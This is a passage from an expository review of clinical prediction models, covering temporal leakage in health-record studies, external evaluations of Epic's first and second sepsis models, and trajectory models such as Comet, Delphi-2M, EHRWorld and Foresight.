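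Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, show how much a similar restriction can change the results. They predicted death in MIMIC-IV from a trajectory model's internal values, from a simplified version of those values called sparse features, and from counts of each type of entry. They gave each method data from either the first 48 hours or the whole stay.

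| Input | AUROC, first 48 hours | AUROC, whole stay |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | 0.914 | 0.975 |
| Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.997 |
| Counts of entries | 0.864 | 0.945 |

The sparse features ranked first and looked almost perfect when the data covered the whole stay, but ranked last when it covered only the first 48 hours. Leakage can therefore lead a developer to choose the wrong model as well as overestimate its performance. Part of the drop is not due to leakage in the narrow sense, because data from a patient's last hours also contains real signs of dying, and death is easier to predict when it is close.

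A developer can isolate the effect of a leak by removing only the suspect entry and keeping the time of prediction fixed. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) removed a leaked input after finding the mistake in their earlier work. Their model predicted death from the first 48 hours of intensive care, but its inputs included the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.834 when they removed it, but they changed how the model scaled some inputs at the same time, so the leak may not account for exactly that difference.

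A drop of 0.02 would be easy to miss without an audit. Uddin and colleagues also excluded MIMIC's diagnosis codes because they could not confirm when any code became available. Their redesigned model still had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.900 in the Boston data, so a model can predict death in intensive care fairly well without diagnosis codes.

The time at which a model makes its prediction must also not depend on the outcome. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common error in which researchers use data up to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but data from the whole stay for everyone else. The model can then learn to treat coming off a ventilator, which tends to happen near discharge, as a sign that a patient will not develop sepsis.

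*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers another test for AI systems that explain their decisions. It gives each piece of evidence a random four-character label and compares the decisions a system makes with the full record against those it makes as the record is released in time order. If a system cites the label of a result that had not arrived yet, it has used hindsight. The test can't catch a system that uses a later result without citing it.

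A model can pass all these checks and still depend on what staff already suspect. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that an order may be on file at the time of prediction because a doctor is already worried. Using that order isn't leakage, but a correct prediction based on it doesn't show that the model could have warned the doctor first.

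### Discharge summaries can leak too

A model that uses notes instead of codes can still be given information recorded after the time of its prediction. Mrs. Hale's discharge summary, written on Wednesday, contains the words "heart attack excluded". A model that used this summary to predict her risk on Monday would be relying on a finding recorded two days later.

A discharge summary can be a fair input for a prediction made at discharge. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) used discharge summaries to predict whether people with cancer would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. The summaries include where each patient went next, and 103 of the 121 lung cancer patients who went to a hospice died within the 90 days. The model made its prediction at discharge, when the destination was already known, so using it wasn't a leak, but it would be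 in a model meant for the first day of the stay.

It is less clear whether notes written before the prediction count as leakage. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. They treated phrases such as "home tomorrow" as leakage and masked them. If a doctor wrote that phrase before the prediction, the model could legitimately have used it. The objection to using it is that a prediction based on the doctor's plan tells the doctor nothing new.

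Their study may contain a more serious leak. The researchers used only notes from the day of surgery for patients who went home the next day, but for patients who stayed longer they used notes up to two days before discharge, which could include several days on the ward. A note from the third day after surgery shows that the patient did not go home on the first day, no matter which words the researchers mask.

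### Products already in use

None of these audits can show how many products in hospitals have the same fault. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, because outsiders can't inspect them, but acknowledge having no evidence for this.

According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), a hospital using a model on a live ward has to repeat the steps used to prepare the training data each time it wants a prediction. A research paper can avoid this test. If the model needs final codes from the current stay, they won't exist yet, and somebody may notice. A smaller leak, such as using the time when staff drew blood as the time when the result arrived, is more likely to go unnoticed. The product would then run normally but perform worse than its developer's tests had suggested.

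Ramadan and colleagues recommend that every paper state where each kind of input comes from and when it becomes available. A hospital could ask a vendor for the same information before buying a model, then test the model on its own patients as data are added to their records.

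## Evaluations of early-warning systems in use in hospitals

Several groups have run tests of this kind on the Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals use. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment improves survival, but the first signs are easy to miss, so a warning is most useful if it arrives before staff suspect sepsis. The model scores patients from structured data alone, so these tests also provide evidence on whether that data is enough to give such a warning.

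Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression whose inputs include demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggests raising an alert at a score between 5 and 8, and most of the hospitals described here used 6.

### What Epic trained the first version to predict

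In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an evaluation of Epic's sepsis prediction model covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff had already given prompt antibiotics to many of the patients with sepsis it flagged. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) had an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

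Singh blamed the gap between the two AUROCs on the label Epic used to train the model, according to Malcom's article for the university, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had trained the model on stays billed as sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill for it. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model that learned this label perfectly would predict when clinicians intervene and would never learn from the cases they missed.

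A later evaluation in Texas describes the label differently, saying that Epic used lactate values to classify patients. Lactate tests may have been among the interventions Singh meant. Only Epic's customers can see its description of the model, so outsiders can't easily check.

Epic objected to the choice of threshold. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Healthcare IT News quotes the company as saying that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases and would not change the AUROC. When a later study found the alerts slow, Epic told Becker's that a lower threshold would make them more timely. Hospitals can therefore adjust the threshold to get fewer false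 alarms or earlier alerts, but not both.

### Scores from before anyone suspected sepsis

A model that relies on doctors' orders may only repeat what the doctors already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of these stays (4.9%), under a definition that combined two official American sets of criteria.

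The tables have no field for when staff first suspected sepsis, so the researchers inferred it from the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The first order was a lactate test in 47.1% of stays, antibiotics in 23.7% and a blood culture in 20.0%.

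For each stay, they took the highest score the model had given before a cut-off, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

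The 0.87 includes scores from after patients developed sepsis, so it doesn't measure how well the model warns of sepsis early. In the last row, the PPV is almost the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis. The figures imply that the model flagged about a fifth of all patients and caught a fifth of those with sepsis, about the same as if it had flagged that many patients at random.

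The model's AUROC depended on which order marked when doctors recognized sepsis. It was 0.61 for scores from before doctors ordered fluids and 0.53 for scores from before they ordered a blood culture. It was 0.49 for the two diagnostic orders together (lactate and blood culture) and 0.55 for the two treatment orders together (antibiotics and fluids). Doctors may order a blood culture when they already strongly suspect sepsis, which may explain why the model performed much better once that order was on file.

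An order is still an imperfect sign of suspicion. Staff placed 38% of the lactate orders through an order set, a bundle that a doctor can select with one click, and some of these may have been routine. The Michigan hospital was also using the model's alerts at the time, so alerts could have prompted some of the orders. Such orders would not explain the model's poor result, though, because the high score would have come before the order and counted as a success.

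#### A second model that ignored orders

The model also had less data at the earlier cut-off. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at recognition and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues divided these patients into five groups by how many orders they had at recognition. In every group, the model did worse before recognition than before patients met the criteria, but the difference was smaller in patients with more orders.

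They also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but no orders from the current stay.

| Scores included | Epic model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Fall in AUROC | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The simple model also fell to chance, so the Epic model's reliance on doctors' orders was probably not the only reason it failed. Roughly, more than half of the Epic model's drop could have come from the earlier cut-off, and the rest from its use of orders and treatments. Kamran and colleagues emphasise the use of orders and treatments, and suggest that including antibiotics as an input made the problem worse.

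#### Why the AUROC could fall below chance

An earlier cut-off also makes the comparison between patients with and without sepsis less even. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, and many had a relevant order before that. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had far more time to reach a high score unless the researchers shortened their records too.

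If a useless model gave every patient a 1% chance of a high score each hour, independently of earlier hours, a patient would have about a 5% chance of at least one high score over 5 hours (1 − 0.99⁵) and a 58% chance over 86 hours. The patients without sepsis, who had the longer period, would appear to be at higher risk, and the AUROC would be well below 0.5. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the effect would be smaller, but it could explain why the Epic model's AUROC was 0.47. The same bias affected the simple model, so the gap between the two models is more informative than either figure alone.

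### Alerts that arrived too late in Texas

The Michigan results come from one university hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. The researchers used Sepsis-3, a common research definition that requires signs of organ damage in a patient for whom staff have ordered cultures and antibiotics. They dated onset to the organ damage.

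Within six hours of an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the onset of sepsis, and the median lead time was 0 minutes. The alert could appear only after a clinician opened the patient's chart, so some scores may have passed the threshold earlier.

The 14.7% figure is uncertain. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert. The researchers counted the 550 whose sepsis began within six hours after the alert, and treated the other 1,703 as if they did not have sepsis. If all 5,433 patients were included, the sensitivity would be 10%. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 1,126 patients had an alert up to six hours before sepsis, which would make the sensitivity 21%, but by either count most patients with sepsis got no useful warning.

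Few studies have tested whether the alerts improve care. Kamran and colleagues cite one that found patients did not get antibiotics sooner. Another compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, but it used billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis. If an alert leads staff to diagnose and code milder cases, the death rate among coded patients falls even if nobody's treatment improves.

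### Differences between hospitals

The first version's performance also varied widely within a single group of hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 22 evaluations of Epic's prediction tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Their sepsis data include nine hospitals from one study, where AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the highest rates of sepsis, at about 12% of stays.

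*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan IHPI) reports that the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Where most patients are already very ill, those about to develop sepsis stand out less, especially in a table of vital signs and laboratory results. A higher rate of sepsis does not lower the AUROC by itself.

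The sepsis model's average AUROC across all 11 sites in the meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues was 0.65. Nine of the sites come from one study, and the other two are evaluations of the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods, so the average draws on less independent evidence than the total of 922,754 patients suggests. From the study by Kamran and colleagues, the meta-analysis used the AUROC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, not the 0.47 for predictions made before treatment. The average therefore doesn't show how well the model performs before clinicians recognize sepsis.

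Epic replied that the evaluations mostly covered its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson says that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients and that researchers had independently tested it in four health systems. The objection is fair, but the older results still matter to many hospitals because more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

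### The second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of adding up weighted inputs, and Epic trained it using the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own past patients. The inputs are still structured data, including diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs given and nurses' flowsheet entries.

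Three evaluations from 2026 cover six health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four of them and shares some researchers with the 2021 evaluation. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the model at Mass General Brigham with its scores hidden from staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) does the same at three hospitals near Boston.

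| Evaluation | Visits and stays | Adapted to local patients? | Scores shown to staff? | AUROC before onset | PPV at about 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | No | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues also ran the first version in the background, so the two versions can be compared on the same patients. The first version's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. They then moved the cut-off time to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had. The second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients it caught before recognition, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across health systems.

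#### Why these scores are probably too high

Most of the people in these newer evaluations were never seriously ill. At Mass General Brigham, 68% went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. A model can fairly easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Dutta and colleagues also tested whether each score predicted sepsis within eight hours, and the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

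Short visits also reverse the bias that may have pushed the Michigan result below chance. At the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 6.8 days, but the usual method takes their highest score from a period before onset and ignores any earlier false alarms.

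Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the early-warning scores hour by hour. At each hour after arrival, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 0.86 and 6 when each stay counted once. When they simulated the common practice of silencing alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later, correct one.

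The AUROC of 0.62 partly reflects how the model was tested and used. The method compares patients at the same hour of their stay, so giving higher scores in the first few hours, when sepsis is most common, does not raise the AUROC. These hospitals also used the model without adapting it. Wong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with locally adapted versions when they scored individual predictions over the next 12 hours. But ward nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hour-by-hour count of false alarms is closer to what they would experience.

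The second version also can't give reliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If the model missed all of them, its sensitivity would fall from the 60% in the table to between 42% and 54%.

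#### Definitions that already contain the orders

Sepsis has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition changes how many cases are counted and how well a model appears to perform. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same patients and scores.

| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
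| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The definition of sepsis also affects the test of early warning. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance when they used only scores from before treatment. With Sepsis-3, excluding scores calculated after an order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference. But they had used cultures or antibiotics to date the onset of Sepsis-3, so this cut-off removed few scores that the main analysis had included.

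A lactate order is a more demanding cut-off because it is not part of the definition. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75, but raised the other main measure, which summarises PPV across thresholds, from 0.24 to 0.38. These opposite changes suggest that the mix of patients had changed, so the 0.75 may not be directly comparable with the 0.89. It is still well above the first version's 0.47.

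Sepsis-3 also leaves out patients who had sepsis but for whom nobody ordered cultures or antibiotics, so an evaluation that uses this definition counts an alert for them as a false alarm. An early-warning model could be most useful for these patients. In the four health systems where staff saw the scores, an alert could also have prompted the orders that made the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

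### Other systems that use structured data

The Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care and death, has a better record than the first sepsis model. Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUROC of 0.79 from seven studies, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. The results ranged from 0.63 among 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 at one of seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system.

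The index uses similar kinds of structured data to the sepsis model, so the label may explain part of the difference. The record gives a definite time for a death or a transfer, but the onset of sepsis depends on how sepsis is defined. Vital signs may also show that a patient is getting worse more reliably than they show why.

However, the 0.79 includes scores from after staff became concerned. The index also raises many false alarms. Across the Yale New Haven hospitals, a threshold of 41 caught half of the patients who deteriorated, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 6%. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the PPV to 14% but caught only 24% of these patients.

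Sepsis Watch, a system from Duke University, has the highest scores of all. It uses demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs patients have received. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on about 205,000 patients at four community sites in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 and varied much less between sites than the AUROC of Epic's first version.

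These figures come from different patients and a different definition of sepsis, so they don't prove that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's second version. They also don't show how much of the performance would remain if the researchers removed every score produced after the first suspicious order. But they make it hard to argue that structured data are too poor for sepsis prediction in general.

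### When clinicians would have started treatment

Even a model that predicted Sepsis-3 perfectly might warn staff too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

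The second version of Epic's sepsis model gave a median of less than 7 hours' notice before sepsis onset, as defined by Sepsis-3, in four of the six health systems. The medians were 1.9 and 4.2 hours in two of the systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham and 2 hours at the hospitals near Boston. An alert can come before the official onset but after many clinicians would have wanted to give antibiotics.

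Most patients with sepsis couldn't be treated 7 hours earlier, though. At Mass General Brigham, half of them met the definition within 4.1 hours of arriving, so treatment would have had to begin before they reached the hospital. The eight cases in the survey must have developed more slowly. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how often the same clinicians would have given antibiotics to similar patients who turned out not to have it.

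Clinicians reading a written case also have time to focus on one patient. In Michigan, staff looking after many patients at once ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The two figures use different definitions of sepsis, but the difference is large enough to suggest that staff on a busy ward don't always act as early as they would when reading a written case. An early-warning model could help them act earlier if its label is the time when treatment should begin, not the time when the patient meets a definition.

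### Did the first version fail because the tables omit too much?

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 might mean that structured data lack what clinicians notice at the bedside. Staff usually acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so something must have worried them. A nurse may have told the doctor, for example, that a patient was newly confused or looked grey.

But the doctor may equally have reacted to a temperature of 39°C already in the flowsheet. Kamran and colleagues did not read the notes from these stays, so their results can't show whether staff relied on information missing from the tables.

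One possible reason the first version of Epic's sepsis model predicted poorly early on is its training label. Epic trained it to predict billed sepsis at the time when clinicians acted, so the training did little to reward recognizing what patients look like several hours earlier. Another possible reason is the shortage of early data, since a patient who has been in hospital for two hours may have one set of vital signs and no laboratory results. The notes might be just as thin at that point, in which case adding them would not help much. The model may also have been too simple to detect combinations of small changes.

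The second version of Epic's sepsis model is the best evidence against missing information as the main cause of the first version's poor performance. It uses the same general kinds of structured data, yet it outperformed the first version on the same patients and kept most of its performance when only predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis were counted. No change of label or method could have produced these results if the structured data had contained no early signs of sepsis. Epic changed the label, the method and the local training together, so it is unclear from this comparison which change mattered most.

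It also can't show that the tables contain everything useful. Even the second version produces three to seven false alarms for each correct one at a sensitivity of 60%, and it does worst in patients who are already in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues suggest that notes could help by recording a suspected infection or an altered mental state, but they did not test this. To test it, researchers would need to give the same model the notes written before the first suspicious order, keep the label and patients the same, and measure how much the predictions improve.

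## Trajectory models trained on coded histories

Epic's sepsis models estimate the risk of one event over the next few hours, whereas a trajectory model predicts every kind of entry in its vocabulary, sometimes decades ahead. Anything that never becomes an entry is therefore missing from both the history the model starts with and the futures it generates.

### What a hospital stay looks like as tokens

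During training, the model receives the start of a patient's sequence and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. If that token was an order for pantoprazole, the penalty would be 1.6 if the model had given it a probability of 20%, and 0.7 at 50%. Software then adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

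The penalty depends only on how well the model predicts the next entry in the record. It was easy to predict that Mrs. Hale would have a second troponin result, because hospitals routinely repeat the test after a few hours. A model can lower its penalty by learning such routines as well as how diseases develop.

The table shows roughly how her stay would appear in the input to Comet, which Epic has since renamed Curiosity. The table assumes the hospital dated her diagnosis codes to Wednesday.

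| Place in the sequence | Tokens | What has no token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Female; age band | |
| Monday, arrival | Visit starts; emergency department; chief complaint of chest pain | Burning pain, 7 out of 10; no breathlessness; daily ibuprofen |
| Monday 19:05 | Troponin; band for the value | |
| Monday 19:30 | Time gap; pantoprazole order | Suspected stomach inflammation |
| Monday 22:05 | Time gap; troponin; band for the value | |
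| Overnight | Time gap | Pain resolved |
| Wednesday 00:00 | R07.9 (chest pain); I10 (high blood pressure) | |
| Wednesday, discharge | Time gap; visit ends | No longer walks unaided |

The two codes appear at midnight because Cosmos, the database of pooled patient records that Epic used, dates diagnoses only to the day. Waxler and colleagues place each diagnosis at the start of its date or the start of the visit, whichever is later, and shuffle diagnoses with the same date. Mrs. Hale's codes are therefore timestamped 11 hours before her doctor wrote the discharge summary.

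Comet has 7,105 tokens, but none for a denied symptom, and it can't represent a symptom getting worse. If Mrs. Hale's pain had risen from 4 to 9 out of 10 overnight instead of stopping, her token sequence would have been the same until somebody responded with a test, a drug or another coded entry.

The successor, which Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, has 14,704 tokens and restores some of this detail, though it still leaves out clinical notes. It takes in blood pressure, weight and medicines that patients report, so it could include the ibuprofen if staff had added it to her medication list. It also separates the collection of a blood sample from the result, which Comet placed at the time of collection.

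### Simulating what comes next

Comet represents time with tokens for ranges, such as three to six months. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, instead pairs each diagnosis with the person's age and gives every possible next event a rate. If the rates (λ) stay constant for a while, the probability that event j comes next is:

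P(j) = λⱼ / Σλ

The average wait until the next event is 1/Σλ, where Σλ is the sum of the rates of all possible events. Suppose a 60-year-old woman has three possible next events: high blood pressure at a rate of 0.06 a year, diabetes at 0.03 and death at 0.01. The rates add up to 0.10 a year, so the average wait is 10 years, and the next event has a 60% chance of being high blood pressure. To simulate her future, software draws an event and a waiting time, adds them to her history, recalculates the rates and draws again.

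Mrs. Hale's stay would add no diagnosis to her history in Delphi-2M. The model leaves out the ICD chapter that contains symptoms such as chest pain. It also keeps only the first record of each disease, and she already had high blood pressure.

Some long simulations reach the token limit before the end of the period. Waxler and colleagues count an unfinished future if it already contains the outcome and discard it if it doesn't. Suppose 6 of 60 simulated futures contain a heart attack, 44 reach the two-year mark without one, and 10 stop early without one. The estimated risk is 6 out of 50, or 12%, although only 10% of all the futures contain one. Futures full of tests and treatments reach the limit soonest, so this method tends to discard simulations of patients who need a lot of care.

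Long histories can also exceed a model's input limit. Comet accepted up to 8,192 tokens, and the software removed the oldest part of longer records, including the patient's age and sex. Its successor accepts up to 16,384 tokens.

### How well current models predict

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict 1,256 diagnoses and death. In tests that compared people of the same sex and similar age, its average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis, and 0.70 when the model had no information from the 10 years before the diagnosis. It did about as well as established risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia. For diabetes, however, a single blood test (HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar) predicted better than the model.

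The researchers also simulated one future from age 60 for each of about 63,600 people. Ten years or more into the simulations, overall disease rates closely matched the real ones. Predictions for individuals were much less accurate. About 17% of predicted diagnoses were correct in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. The simulations are better for estimating how many people in a large group will develop a disease than for identifying which people will.

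Curiosity's dataset is far larger, with 191 million patients. Nagarathnam and colleagues reserved a tenth of them for testing. For adults leaving hospital, Curiosity predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the earlier version and 0.719 for a model trained only on that task. For adults entering hospital, it predicted a recorded death within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.942. Curiosity's estimates of how long adults would stay in hospital were off by an average of 2.77 days.

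*EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single hospital stay in more detail. Its models are general language models trained further on 110,513 stays from MIMIC-IV, which contain about 17.5 million events. At each step, the model receives the tests and treatments that staff actually ordered and predicts the test results, so it doesn't have to predict what staff will do.

EHRWorld uses notes only for background. Another language model reads the discharge summary and extracts the patient's age, sex and diagnoses, with the reasons for each diagnosis. The simulation treats this information as known from the moment of admission, which causes the same kind of leakage as using final codes. All events during the stay come from structured entries. For Mrs. Hale, the model could start on Monday evening with "heart attack excluded" but would never receive the nurse's note that her pain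 had resolved.

In 579 test stays, 71.6% of the numbers that the largest version of EHRWorld generated were within 25% of the real values, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. When the models received the real history before each prediction, instead of their own earlier predictions, the figures rose to 80.6% and 78.9%. Mu and colleagues compared EHRWorld only with other language models, not with repeating the patient's last result, which could work well for measurements that seldom change much.

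They also planned to exclude stays above the 90th percentile for length or for certain counts of tests and drugs. This would remove many of the most complicated patients, but the paper reports stays of more than 100 days in the final dataset, which the rule should have excluded.

Older studies provide little evidence on whether such models work elsewhere. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, 2025) reviewed 84 studies published up to May 2023. Fifty-nine (70%) had a high risk of bias, and only seven (8%) tested whether the model still worked in other places, periods or groups of patients. The most common task was predicting the diagnoses at the next visit, so both the inputs and the outcomes were codes.

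### A model trained on concepts from notes

Developers can also build the sequence from notes. In *Foresight*, Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024) used software to find medical concepts, including symptoms and findings, in free text. They then trained a trajectory model on the concepts in time order. The data covered 811,336 patients from a London hospital trust, a London mental health trust and MIMIC-III.

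This approach could recover Mrs. Hale's ibuprofen use and difficulty walking from her notes. But the software missed about 19% of the concepts in a test set, and about 5% of those it extracted were wrong. It also labelled each concept as affirmed or denied, with an F1 score of 0.95.

Labelling a concept as denied helps a trajectory model only if the denial gets its own token, such as "breathlessness, denied". If developers use the label just to remove denied concepts, a patient who denied breathlessness looks the same in the data as one whose notes never mention it. The same problem arises with recovery, because a concept for chest pain doesn't show that the pain has stopped.

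Kraljevic and colleagues had Foresight generate ten candidates for each new disorder in a patient's timeline. At least one candidate was correct 68% of the time at the London hospital and 88% of the time in MIMIC-III. The researchers did not train the same model on codes from the same patients, so these results don't measure how much the notes helped.

Foresight was much better at predicting concepts that had appeared before. At the London hospital, its top candidate appeared within 30 days 83% of the time for recurring concepts and 43% of the time for new ones. Long-term diseases recur in notes, but doctors also copy old text, so some correct predictions may only reflect copied text.

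### A predicted date is a recording date

Comet's training sequences generally list events in the order staff documented them. If a simulated future includes a first code for high blood pressure in eight months, the model predicts that the code will be recorded then. The patient may already have the disease, since this code can be recorded many months late.

Kraljevic and colleagues acknowledge that a long-term disease can appear in the record a year before or after it began. They therefore counted a prediction as correct if the predicted concept appeared at any time within a set period. At the London hospital, the share of correct top predictions for disorders rose from 55% with a 30-day limit to 64% with no limit, because some predicted disorders appeared after the 30 days.

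Using the recording date also makes early detection hard to judge. Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on patients in the year before their first code for one of 18 diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts or joints and related tissues. For most of these diseases, it flagged more than a quarter of the patients weeks before the code. But the researchers point out that the model may have picked up on tests doctors were already doing to investigate the disease.

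For acute pancreatitis, which usually starts suddenly, Comet did little better than chance until the day of diagnosis. It gave earlier warnings for slower diseases such as cancer and chronic viral hepatitis. This pattern fits both explanations, since slow diseases can cause abnormal results months before a diagnosis and also give doctors months to investigate.

### Diagnoses with no end date

Delphi-2M records the date when a diagnosis first appears, but not when the condition ends or whether it recurs. A person who had one episode of depression at 30 has the same token as someone who has been depressed ever since that age.

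Although a diagnosis token has no end date, the model can still learn how long the diagnosis usually affects risk. Shmatko and colleagues found that septicaemia (a severe bloodstream infection) raised the predicted risk of death sharply but only for a short time, whereas the effect of cancer lasted for years.

But this is an average over everyone with the diagnosis. Suppose that 60 of 100 people with an old code for depression have recovered and have a 2% risk of some later outcome, while the other 40 are still ill and have a 10% risk. If their records are otherwise alike, the best prediction for each of them is 5.2%. That is correct for the group, but too high for those who have recovered and about half the true risk for those who are still ill.

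### Forecasts of coding and care

Delphi-2M also learned which records UK Biobank had for each person. Its data came from general practices, hospitals, registries and participants' own reports, but not every source covered every person at all times. If someone's hospital records were missing, so was every diagnosis made only in hospital. One hospital diagnosis therefore indicated that a person had hospital records, where other diagnoses could also appear.

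For diseases found only in hospital records, predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people who already had another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, the difference was eightfold. Some of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from missing sources. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which analyses a model trained on the same kind of data, uses the source of each diagnosis to help interpret what the model has learned.

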